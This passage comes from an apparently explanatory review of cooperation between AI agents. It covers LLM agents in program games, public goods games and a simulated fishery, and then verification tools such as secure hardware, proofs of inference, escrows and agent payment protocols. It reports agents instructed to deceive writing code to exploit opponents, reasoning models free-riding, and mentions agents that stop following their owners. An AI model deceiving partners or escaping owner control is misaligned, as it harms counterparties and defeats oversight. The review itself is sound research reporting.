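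These are good scores for reading code but less reassuring as a basis for trust, because an agent with 88 per cent accuracy misjudges about one program in eight. The question was also easier than in a program game, where a player must predict how the other program will respond to the player's own. And nobody had written these programs to fool a language model.

In a further experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code. The agents played ten matches of ten moves each, and between matches they saw the result and each other's code and wrote new programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the agents one of three instructions: maximise their score, maximise it cooperatively and without deception, or use deception wherever it helped. The researchers ran each pairing ten times independently.

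The deceptive agents wrote more programs to exploit opponents, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents. The cooperative agents lost only moderately to the others, partly because they wrote defences into their code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and converged on variants of tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

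This success owed little to program equilibrium. Programs examined their opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, when they relied on the history of play. A program that relies on history can't respond to a defection on the last move, but one that reads its opponent's code could predict it. In this version of the game, mutual cooperation gave each program 3 per move and defecting against a cooperator gave 5. Against tit for tat, a program that cooperates nine times and then defects therefore scores 32, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout.

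Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used replicator dynamics to see which instructions would spread through a population of agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive instruction could take over, depending on how common each was at the start, so reading code still left the agents with a problem of equilibrium selection. In the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to each other, reading code worked against the cooperative instruction, and agents told simply to maximise their score always took over.

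Agents seem to coordinate more easily when they have no incentive to cheat. Lin and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite an agent's program as the best response to its partner's current program, using scores and error messages as feedback. They report that this solved several standard coordination games and a task in which agents gather food together. None of these was a social dilemma, so the results don't show that the method would produce cooperation when agents can gain by defecting.

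### Larger groups

Tit for tat works between two players because each can see who defected and respond to that player alone. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in games where this was impossible. Three small recent models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) wrote more than 9,000 strategies as code, half with an instruction to favour the group and half with an instruction to favour themselves. Groups of up to 256 players then played 20 rounds of games such as a public goods game. Players could not communicate, and each saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

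The researchers simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of users with higher payoffs. In the larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate the population, and everyone had low welfare. Tewolde and colleagues found that selection had the opposite effect with their mechanisms.

The payoffs explain much of the difference. In the public goods game, contributions double and the whole group shares them, so a player who withholds a contribution of 1 gives up only its own share of the doubled amount. The gain from withholding in a group of $n$ is

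$$1 - \frac{2}{n},$$

which is 0.5 in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. In the larger group, a single defection also barely changes the count that the others see. Repetition alone gives such a group no good way to single out a free rider, whereas a contract could still make that player pay.

### Agents that write their own laws

Longer games over a shared resource are closer to real institutions, because agents have to notice a problem and keep an agreement going as conditions change. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had five agents share a fishery for 12 rounds. Each agent needed a catch of 7 per round to survive. After each harvest, the remaining fish doubled, up to the lake's capacity. With a capacity of 100, the agents could take 50 per round indefinitely, and they needed only 35.

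The agents could talk, and in half of the main experiment they could also propose laws written as short Python programs. Software tested each law and showed voters its likely effects. Laws that won a majority ran automatically every round. In each condition, Rehm ran eight models five times each, for a total of 40 runs.

| Condition | Lasted 12 rounds with nobody starving |
|---|---|
| Ample fish, no laws | 52.5% |
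| Ample fish, laws | 75.0% |
| Just enough fish, no laws | 5.0% |
| Just enough fish, laws | 5.0% |
| Too few fish, no laws | 0.0% |
| Too few fish, laws | 2.5% |
| Too few fish, laws and extended reasoning | 27.5% |
| Too few fish, laws and a reserve of 100 units | 27.5% |
| Too few fish, one agent can pass laws alone | 15.0% |

The improvement with ample fish is promising but uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrected for six comparisons. In the harshest condition, the lake's capacity fell to 56, which allowed a catch of 28 per round, exactly enough for four agents. A law removing one agent could have saved the rest. Agents often proposed such laws, but across the main runs they passed only 1.6 per cent of those whose preview named the agent to be removed, compared with 35 per cent of proposed catch limits.

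An agent is rational to vote against its own removal, and once the victim is known, no law that removes an agent benefits everyone. But before anyone knows who will be removed, all five agents should prefer a deal in which they draw lots to remove one and the other four then fish within the limit. Each would have an 80 per cent chance of surviving under this deal, compared with about 9 per cent in the harshest condition with laws, where an average of 0.45 agents survived to the end.

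A controlled experiment supports the idea that timing matters. Rehm showed agents versions of the same law. They approved it 8 per cent of the time when it would remove a named agent at once, and 55 per cent of the time when the removal would come in a later crisis. Showing voters the full code did not close the gap. The reserve helped in a different way, by letting agents compensate those who fell short. Of the 11 successful runs with the reserve, 10 kept all five agents alive, whereas every successful run with extended reasoning involved removing an agent.

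Rehm considers voting the main bottleneck, but the runs in which one agent could pass laws alone suggest there were others. In those runs, every proposed law to remove an agent passed, yet only 15 per cent of the runs avoided starvation. Some laws probably came too late, and removing an agent doesn't help if the others keep overfishing.

Agents also exhausted a shared resource in other experiments. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four agents each tried to keep their own electricity running and were not told to protect their shared reserve. They overused it, which defeated their own aim.

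### Whether more capable models cooperate more

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models become free riders in public goods games. In the one-shot dilemmas of Tewolde and colleagues, the older GPT-4o was the only model that often cooperated. But GPT-4o also had the lowest average score under repetition, mediation and contracts, which can make cooperation serve an agent's own interests.

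Experiments with shared resources give similar results. GovSim, a 2024 study, introduced the kind of simulated fishery that Rehm used and found that few models could sustain it. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most failures occurred because models could not reason about the long-term consequences of taking too much. Extended reasoning raised the success rate in Rehm's harshest condition from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent.

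The simplest explanation is that more capable models follow their incentives more closely, so they defect when defection is the dominant strategy and cooperate more reliably when a mechanism makes cooperation in their interest. If so, the habitual cooperation of older models is not a reliable basis for cooperation among future agents, and good mechanisms should become more useful as agents improve.

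The evidence for this explanation is still thin. GPT-4o is a single model that differs from the newer ones in many ways besides capability. Extended reasoning can't fully explain the results either, because Gemini scored about as well without it (0.85 under mediation and 1.14 under contracts) as with it (0.87 and 1.06). Models also respond to things that should not affect a rational player. In Rehm's experiment, changing one sentence of framing raised the share of agents that voted for their own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent.

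Greater capability also helps agents less with selecting an equilibrium than with understanding incentives. An agent can calculate that a contract makes cooperation dominant without knowing anything about its partner. In a stag hunt, however, the best action depends on what the partner will do, so better reasoning helps only if it leads both agents to the same expectation. When two agents prefer different agreements, each may reason correctly and still insist on the one it prefers.

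## What verification and enforcement would take in practice

Every theorem showing that AI agents can reach a better equilibrium assumes that they can see one another's commitments, believe them, and rely on something to enforce them. Haupt and colleagues built enforcement into their simulation, and Tennenholtz's program games assume that the program a player shows is the one that runs. Optimists expect these assumptions to be more realistic for AI agents than for people, because software can sign agreements, transfer money and keep exact records at almost no cost. Sceptics reply that a large neural network is harder to read than a legal contract, and that somebody has to build, pay for and control the enforcement mechanism.

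The two sides often have different parts of enforcement in mind. A complete system has to do five things:

1. Identify the agent that made the promise, even if it comes back under another name.
2. Establish which model the agent runs and with what instructions, if the promise concerns how it will decide.
3. Observe what the agent does.
4. Judge whether that breached the agreement.
5. Impose a cost that the agent or its owner cannot escape.

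If any of these is weak, the penalty has to be larger. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the opening section, a defector gains 1, so a certain penalty only has to exceed 1. If tracing the agent, noticing the breach, judging it correctly and collecting the penalty each succeed 90 per cent of the time, independently, a defector is penalised in only 66 per cent of cases, and the penalty has to exceed 1.52. If each step succeeds half the time, it has to exceed 16.

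Large penalties are dangerous when the judge also makes mistakes. If a defector pays with probability $q$ and an innocent cooperator with probability $f$, a penalty $S$ deters defection only if

$$(q - f)\,S > 1.$$

With $f$ at 5 per cent, the reliable system needs a penalty of about 1.65, which lowers each cooperator's payoff by 0.08 on average. The unreliable system needs a penalty of 80, which lowers it by 4 on average. Cooperation raises a player's payoff only from 1 to 2, so nobody should sign an agreement that uses the unreliable system.

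### Ways to make a promise believable

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys ways advanced AI systems might make credible promises to one another. A good method would work for many kinds of agreement and many AI designs, and would require resources worth less than the agreements themselves. Leskelä finds no method that clearly meets all three criteria.

Inspection would allow the most detailed promises, but whether it is possible depends on how the agents are built. Leskelä thinks systems trained at large scale may be as opaque to one another as human brains are, or more so, since people at least share an evolutionary history. Later systems might redesign themselves to be readable if that got them better deals. Even then, inspecting an agent could miss something it had set up elsewhere beforehand, such as a second program acting on its behalf.

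Agents that can't read one another could turn to a third party. Leskelä describes an arbitrator with far more computing power than any of them, which judges whether their promises are sincere. If several agents build it together, none can easily bias it in secret. But the arbitrator might need an enormous advantage, since human researchers have struggled for years to understand a worm with only 302 neurons. A less demanding alternative is a network of partial trust. Agent A might trust B because they share components, and B might trust C because they have dealt with each other before, so A and C can reach an agreement through B. But trust weakens along the chain. If each link is reliable 90 per cent of the time, a chain of three links is reliable about 73 per cent of the time.

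Reputation requires no access to an agent's workings, but Leskelä considers it unreliable when stakes grow over time, because an agent planning a large betrayal later has good reason to be honest now. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a 0.8 chance of another round, for example, a player expects four more rounds and gains 1 in each by keeping its partner's cooperation. The player therefore does better by cheating, even if it loses its reputation, whenever cheating once would gain it more than 4.

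Leskelä also considers automatic devices and delegation. An automatic device can be simple enough for everyone to understand, like the Soviet system reportedly built to launch a nuclear response on sensor readings alone. Few useful agreements are that simple. Delegation means sending a representative with different goals. A manager whose job is to keep a company in a market regardless of profit is harder to scare off than an owner who wants profit. The other side must still believe the representative has those goals.

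Joint control of resources, which is not on Leskelä's list, doesn't require understanding anyone's goals. Two agents can put money in an account that pays out only with both signatures, so neither can withdraw it alone. The arrangement binds them only up to the amount in the account, and it creates a new bargaining problem, since either can refuse to sign until it gets a larger share.

These methods may favour cooperation over extortion, because most of them need some effort from the party receiving the promise, and Leskelä points out that the target of a threat has little reason to help verify it. The exception is the simple automatic device, which works well for destructive threats but poorly for trade.

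### What access to an agent's model reveals

A neural network's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the network, but they contain no readable statement of what it will do. CliqueBot's rule takes one line of code, whereas a language model's choice comes from billions of calculations on its whole input, and no particular weight represents keeping promises.

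Testers can run the model on sample inputs, but they can't cover every situation it might meet. The same weights also produce different behavior under different instructions. In Rehm's experiment, a single sentence of framing changed the behavior. An inspector therefore needs the agent's instructions, memory and tools as well as its weights.

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a network. It can link some patterns of internal activity to particular concepts. These links may give warning of deception, but they are far from enough to certify that no input will ever lead the model to break an agreement. Leskelä adds that an agent whose decisions can be interpreted isn't necessarily predictable in a specific negotiation, especially if it is more capable than its inspector or is trying to mislead.

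A more practical approach is to restrict the model with ordinary code. If all of a purchasing agent's payments must pass through a short program that blocks amounts above 500, its partners need to check only that program. This guarantees that the agent won't overspend, but not that it will bargain honestly.

### Secure hardware

Partners also need to know that the program they checked is the one running. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip designed to keep even the computer's owner from reading or altering what runs inside. It can produce a signed statement, called a remote attestation, that identifies the code. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites a finding that this protection slows Nvidia's Hopper chips by no more than 7 per cent, a small enough slowdown to make it practical for large language models.

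An attestation can show which model and which restricting program are running, but not how the model will behave or whether the owner is running another agent elsewhere. It also requires trusting the chip's maker. Schlegel and Sun list several demonstrated attacks that recover secrets indirectly, for example from the timing of memory operations.

They are mainly interested in another use of secure hardware, letting an agent commit to forgetting. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but after seeing it no longer needs to pay. An agent inside secure hardware could examine the information, make an offer, and delete what it saw if the sale fell through. The same method might help the two countries in the earlier example, where inspectors who came to measure an army would also discover its weak point. A program could report only whether the army was strong and then erase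 the rest. The deletion is credible only if no other information left the secure hardware.

### Cryptographic proofs of computation

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was correct without relying on a chip maker. The provider of a model first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, which prevents the provider from substituting a different model later. For each output, the provider then proves, without revealing the weights, that a model with that fingerprint produces that output from the given input.

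*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such proofs work for neural networks. Most of a network's calculation consists of very long sums. A procedure called sumcheck checks a sum of $2^n$ terms in $n$ short rounds, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. In each round the verifier sends a random number that the prover must answer consistently, and a false total almost certainly fails. For operations awkward to express as sums, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a table of valid pairs.

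Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing one takes a lot of computation. The table gives figures that Xia and colleagues collected for producing proofs. A token is a word or part of a word. The figures are only roughly comparable because the systems ran on different hardware.

| System | What it proved | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds |
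| DeepProve | Text from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 174 tokens a minute at best |
| DeepProve | Text from Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 86 tokens a minute at best |
| zkAgent | Text from GPT-2 | About 0.3 seconds a token |
| VeriLoRA | One training step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds |

The training step takes about a thousand times longer with a proof than without. The slowdown can be worse for long answers, because a language model makes a new pass for each token. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer one pass at a time with zkLLM would take about 18 days. Newer systems avoid much of this delay by proving the whole text at once, although most published results are for models far smaller than those behind capable agents. Xia and colleagues also list a company's claim of 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model.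 That speed would make proofs practical for many uses, but the claim comes from a blog post that was not peer reviewed.

Partial checks are much faster than full proofs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof with a 7-billion-parameter model. In its own method, the provider commits to a record of the whole calculation, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and then reveals the values along a path through the network. The client checks these in about 12 milliseconds. The path covers only part of the calculation, so this is closer to a spot check than to a full proof. Spot checks can still deter cheating, but if a client checks one answer in a hundred, the penalty must be at least a hundred times the gain from cheating.

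Neither kind of proof shows that an agent is trustworthy. A perfect proof can show that a particular model wrote "I will deliver on Friday", but not that the model intends to deliver, that the information it received was true, or that anything arrived on Friday.

### An escrow between two purchasing agents

Many agreements don't depend on knowing how an agent thinks. Suppose two hospitals use AI agents to buy supplies. The first hospital's agent offers the second's 100 for a survey of glove suppliers, due by noon on Friday. The survey is worth 150 to the first hospital. A careful survey costs the second hospital 60 to produce, and a useless one costs 10. If the first hospital pays in advance, the second earns 90 from a useless survey and only 40 from a careful one. If the second hospital delivers before being paid, the first can keep the survey and not pay.

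An escrow holds the money until the work is done. The agents could use a smart contract for this, a program that holds and pays out money on a blockchain, which is a transaction record that many computers maintain together. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for such escrows on the Ethereum blockchain. The client names a provider, a deadline and an evaluator, and deposits the price. The provider then submits the work. The contract pays the provider if the evaluator approves the work and refunds the client if the evaluator rejects it. If the deadline passes with no decision, anyone can trigger a refund.

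Code handles the payment well. The first agent can't withdraw its 100 once the second has started work, and the second can't collect before approval. Code also records when the second agent submits something, but in the reference program, the agent can still submit after the deadline, and the evaluator can still approve, until somebody claims the refund. For a shipment of gloves, the contract would need a courier or a sensor to report the delivery, and both agents would have to trust that report.

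Someone has to judge the quality of the survey. The second agent gives the contract only a short reference to the work, such as a digital fingerprint of the file, which doesn't show whether the survey is careful or useless. Without a judge, the agreement has no way to check this, and economists would call it an incomplete contract. Sometimes the parties can define quality in a way a program can check, for instance by requiring software to pass a set of tests. That is difficult for a survey, because the client is paying partly for judgment about what matters.

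The standard lets the client act as evaluator, but this brings back the original conflict, because the first agent could reject a good survey, recover its 100 and keep the file. An independent evaluator avoids this, but Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious one can approve or reject arbitrarily, and the standard provides no appeal. If the evaluator does nothing, the client can get a refund even if the provider submitted on time. In the reference program, the evaluator receives any fee only on approval, which gives it a reason to approve bad work. Paying the fee for either decision would remove that bias.

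Language models could do the judging cheaply. In the online discussion of *ERC-8183*, a developer describes a test in which two of three models accepted a delivery and the third found the evidence insufficient. The score of 0.667 was below the developer's threshold, so the system rejected the work. Using several models reduces the influence of any one model's errors, but they may share weaknesses that a provider can learn to exploit.

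Another contributor to the *ERC-8183* discussion proposes choosing evaluators at random and requiring deposits that they forfeit for bad decisions. Somebody would have to judge those decisions, and the expected loss would have to exceed the gain from corruption. In the example, a provider who has produced a useless survey would pay up to 100 for a false approval. If one in four corrupt decisions is discovered, the evaluator's deposit has to be at least 400, four times the price of the job.

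### How participants exploit smart contracts

Smart contracts have already bound strangers and their software to agreements. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) reports studies in which such commitment devices coordinated algorithmic traders with millions to billions of dollars at stake. Several of the researchers worked for blockchain organisations and favour wider use of the technology, but much of their paper is about how participants exploit it.

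The computers that maintain a blockchain take turns choosing which transactions to add and in what order. The operator of the computer whose turn it is can often see other people's orders before they take effect. Suppose a token costs 10 and an agent submits an order to buy at any price up to 11. The operator can buy first at 10 and sell to the agent at 11. This is safe for the operator because the contract carries out the agent's order exactly as written. Sun and colleagues attribute such gains to mediators acting strategically, which most research on cooperative AI assumes won't happen.

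One example of the problem is two cars at a junction, where a public signal tells each driver whether to go fast, proceed with caution or stop. A driver who goes fast while the other stops gets a payoff of 7, and the one who stops gets 2. With the mix of signals in this example, each driver averages about 4.3 by obeying. But when the signal tells one to stop and the other to proceed with caution, either would gain 1 by going fast instead. A deposit of more than 1, which a driver loses by disobeying, removes that temptation, but it doesn't stop a driver from bribing whoever runs the signal. A driver who always gets to go fast while the other stops gets about 2.7 more than the 4.3 average each time, and because the signal is supposed to be random, no single result proves that anyone cheated.

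Deposits also fail when the possible gain is far larger than the amount at risk. Sun and colleagues mention a $20 million loss caused by exploiting such an imbalance, and conclude that monitoring followed by penalties works poorly when rare opportunities are extremely valuable. They also suggest that an agent that benefits from committing first could flood the network with traffic so that others' commitments don't arrive in time.

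*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical proof tool to examine four sets of rules for payments by AI agents. In one case, a seller could hand over a digital product while the payment was still awaiting confirmation, and the payment could then be cancelled. The specification recommended waiting for confirmation but didn't require it. Jiang and colleagues added that requirement and used the tool to prove that the flaw was gone and that normal purchases still worked.

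Across 86 such tests, the researchers found 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies. These are weaknesses in the rules as written, not thefts, and they confirmed only ten representative ones with working demonstrations or similar evidence. In many cases, each step is valid by itself, but the transaction as a whole isn't what the user authorised.

### What identity and payment protocols enforce

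Agents already make payments in large numbers. x402, one of the protocols Jiang and colleagues studied, reported more than 75 million transactions in a recent 30-day period. A server that charges for access replies to an agent's request with a price, and the agent tries again with a signed payment attached. The server can use an intermediary called a facilitator to handle the blockchain side of the payment. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, offers a facilitator that verifies payments in one step and settles them in another. According to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, the facilitator never holds the money. So it can't steal the payment, but it also can't hold the money until the buyer is satisfied, as an escrow would.

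AP2 addresses the different problem of how a merchant can know that a person authorised an agent's purchase. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user signs two digital documents called mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. UCP, a shopping standard that works with AP2, describes the first as protecting the business and the second as protecting the funds. A user who won't be present can sign limits in advance, such as a maximum price, and authorise the agent's cryptographic key to complete a purchase within them. The merchant and the payment companies must check the mandates with ordinary code, not a language model, because the design treats the agent as a potential attacker.

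One of AP2's rules still relies on the agent to follow it. An agent must not present the same kind of advance authorisation again until it has received a rejection of the previous one, because it could otherwise approve several purchases when the user wanted one. A merchant who sees only its own sale can't tell whether the agent has broken this rule, so a payment company would have to detect the violation.

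The table summarises what these systems enforce. It includes the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which gives an agent a restricted payment token to use at a merchant's checkout. Jiang and colleagues also analysed ACP.

| System | What it enforces | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| x402 | Verification of a signed payment before access | Whether the product is any good |
| AP2 | A match between the purchase and what the user signed | Resolving disputes |
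| ACP | Limits on a token's amount, merchant, session and expiry date | Whether the purchase was what the user wanted |
| ERC-8183 | Payment on approval, refund on rejection or expiry | Judging the work |

A signature shows that someone used a particular key, but it doesn't establish how an agent will bargain, because the owner can connect a different model to the same key the next day. ERC-8183 recommends a companion standard, ERC-8004, for recording agents' identities and reputations, but a record is useful only if agents can't easily replace a bad one. Sun and colleagues note that software can create false identities more easily than people can. In an earlier version of AP2, companies were expected to start with manually maintained lists of approved agents. Maintaining these lists is slow, but it makes a lost identity hard to replace.

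### Who pays the enforcer, and who controls it

Enforcement can create another social dilemma. Suppose five agents share a fishery, and a patrol that costs 2 would save each of them 1 by preventing overfishing. The group would gain 5 in total, but an agent that paid for the patrol alone would get back only 1, so each prefers that another pay. They could sign a contract to share the cost, but then someone would have to enforce that contract. Social scientists call this the second-order problem, because enforcing the first agreement requires the agents to cooperate again.

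Free-riding on enforcement is much less serious for private contracts. An escrow service can charge the parties and refuse to serve anyone who doesn't pay, so neither hospital can free-ride. But a fishing agent that refuses to pay for the patrol still benefits from a healthier lake, because the others can't exclude it. One solution is for each agent to put 0.4 in an escrow that pays for the patrol only if all five contribute, and otherwise returns the money. As with a contract that needs every signature, contributing is safe, but nobody contributing is still an equilibrium.

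Leskelä's powerful arbitrator would have to be worth its cost to the agents that fund it. As they complete their most valuable agreements, the gains from further ones may become too small to pay for it. Leskelä sees a hopeful side to this, since the arbitrator might then have done most of its work and the agents might need it only during a dangerous early period.

An enforcer strong enough to control powerful agents can also exploit them. Suppose an escrow operator holds 1,000, earns 10 a year in fees, and has a 90 per cent chance of staying in business each year. Its expected future fees are worth 90, so its reputation alone gives it little reason not to take the 1,000. Fees high enough to change this would discourage honest customers.

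Putting the rules in code doesn't necessarily remove the need to trust an enforcer. The reference program for ERC-8183 lets an administrator replace the code, or raise the platform's fee to 100 per cent after a client has deposited money. A version without an administrator would be safer from theft, but nobody could fix a mistake in it. Spreading control over many computers avoids a single owner, though each operator still has opportunities to profit by choosing the order of transactions. Leskelä suggests an arbitrator that verifies promises but cannot punish. Agents would have less to fear from it, but it could still lie about which agents to trust.

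Deposits address both problems most directly. The money is already held when a breach occurs, so nobody has to pursue the offender, and forfeited deposits can pay for monitoring. The enforcer can put up a deposit too. But an agent's deposit has to be large enough to deter its most profitable breach, which ties up a lot of money, and nobody can calculate the right amount without knowing what a capable agent might gain. Small agents may be unable to afford the deposit.

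Automatic penalties remove the temptation to leave punishment to someone else. They suit breaches that code can detect, such as a missed payment, and work badly when the facts need interpretation. Leskelä warns that in nuclear deterrence, unforeseen details such as unusual weather have nearly caused mistaken launches. A delay before the penalty takes effect gives people time to correct an error, but it also gives an offender time to move its assets.

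Assigning liability shifts the enforcement problem to existing institutions. The earlier version of AP2 proposes that responsibility for a disputed purchase should nearly always fall on a user, merchant or card issuer rather than an AI agent. The mandates serve as evidence. If the user asked for red shoes but approved a final order for blue ones, the signed order shows that approval. Comparing the purchase with the user's signed limits shows whether the agent exceeded the budget. Payment networks would still set their own rules on who pays.

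Holding owners liable for damage gives them a reason to supervise their agents, but only up to what they can lose. Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of causing 1,000 in damage. An owner who would have to pay all of it has a financial reason to spend up to 100 on preventing the accident, but an owner with only 200 to lose has reason to spend no more than 20. Compulsory insurance or a deposit could close that gap. Courts also have to find the owner and collect the money, which is hard across borders.

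Owner liability and deposits may be enough to enforce agreements made by agents that buy supplies for known companies, because the sums are limited, the owners have assets, and existing courts can settle disputes that the code can't. These measures are much weaker for agents that people can't control. Holding an owner liable doesn't restrain an agent that has stopped following the owner's instructions, and a deposit deters it only if it values the money more than what it could gain by breaking the agreement.
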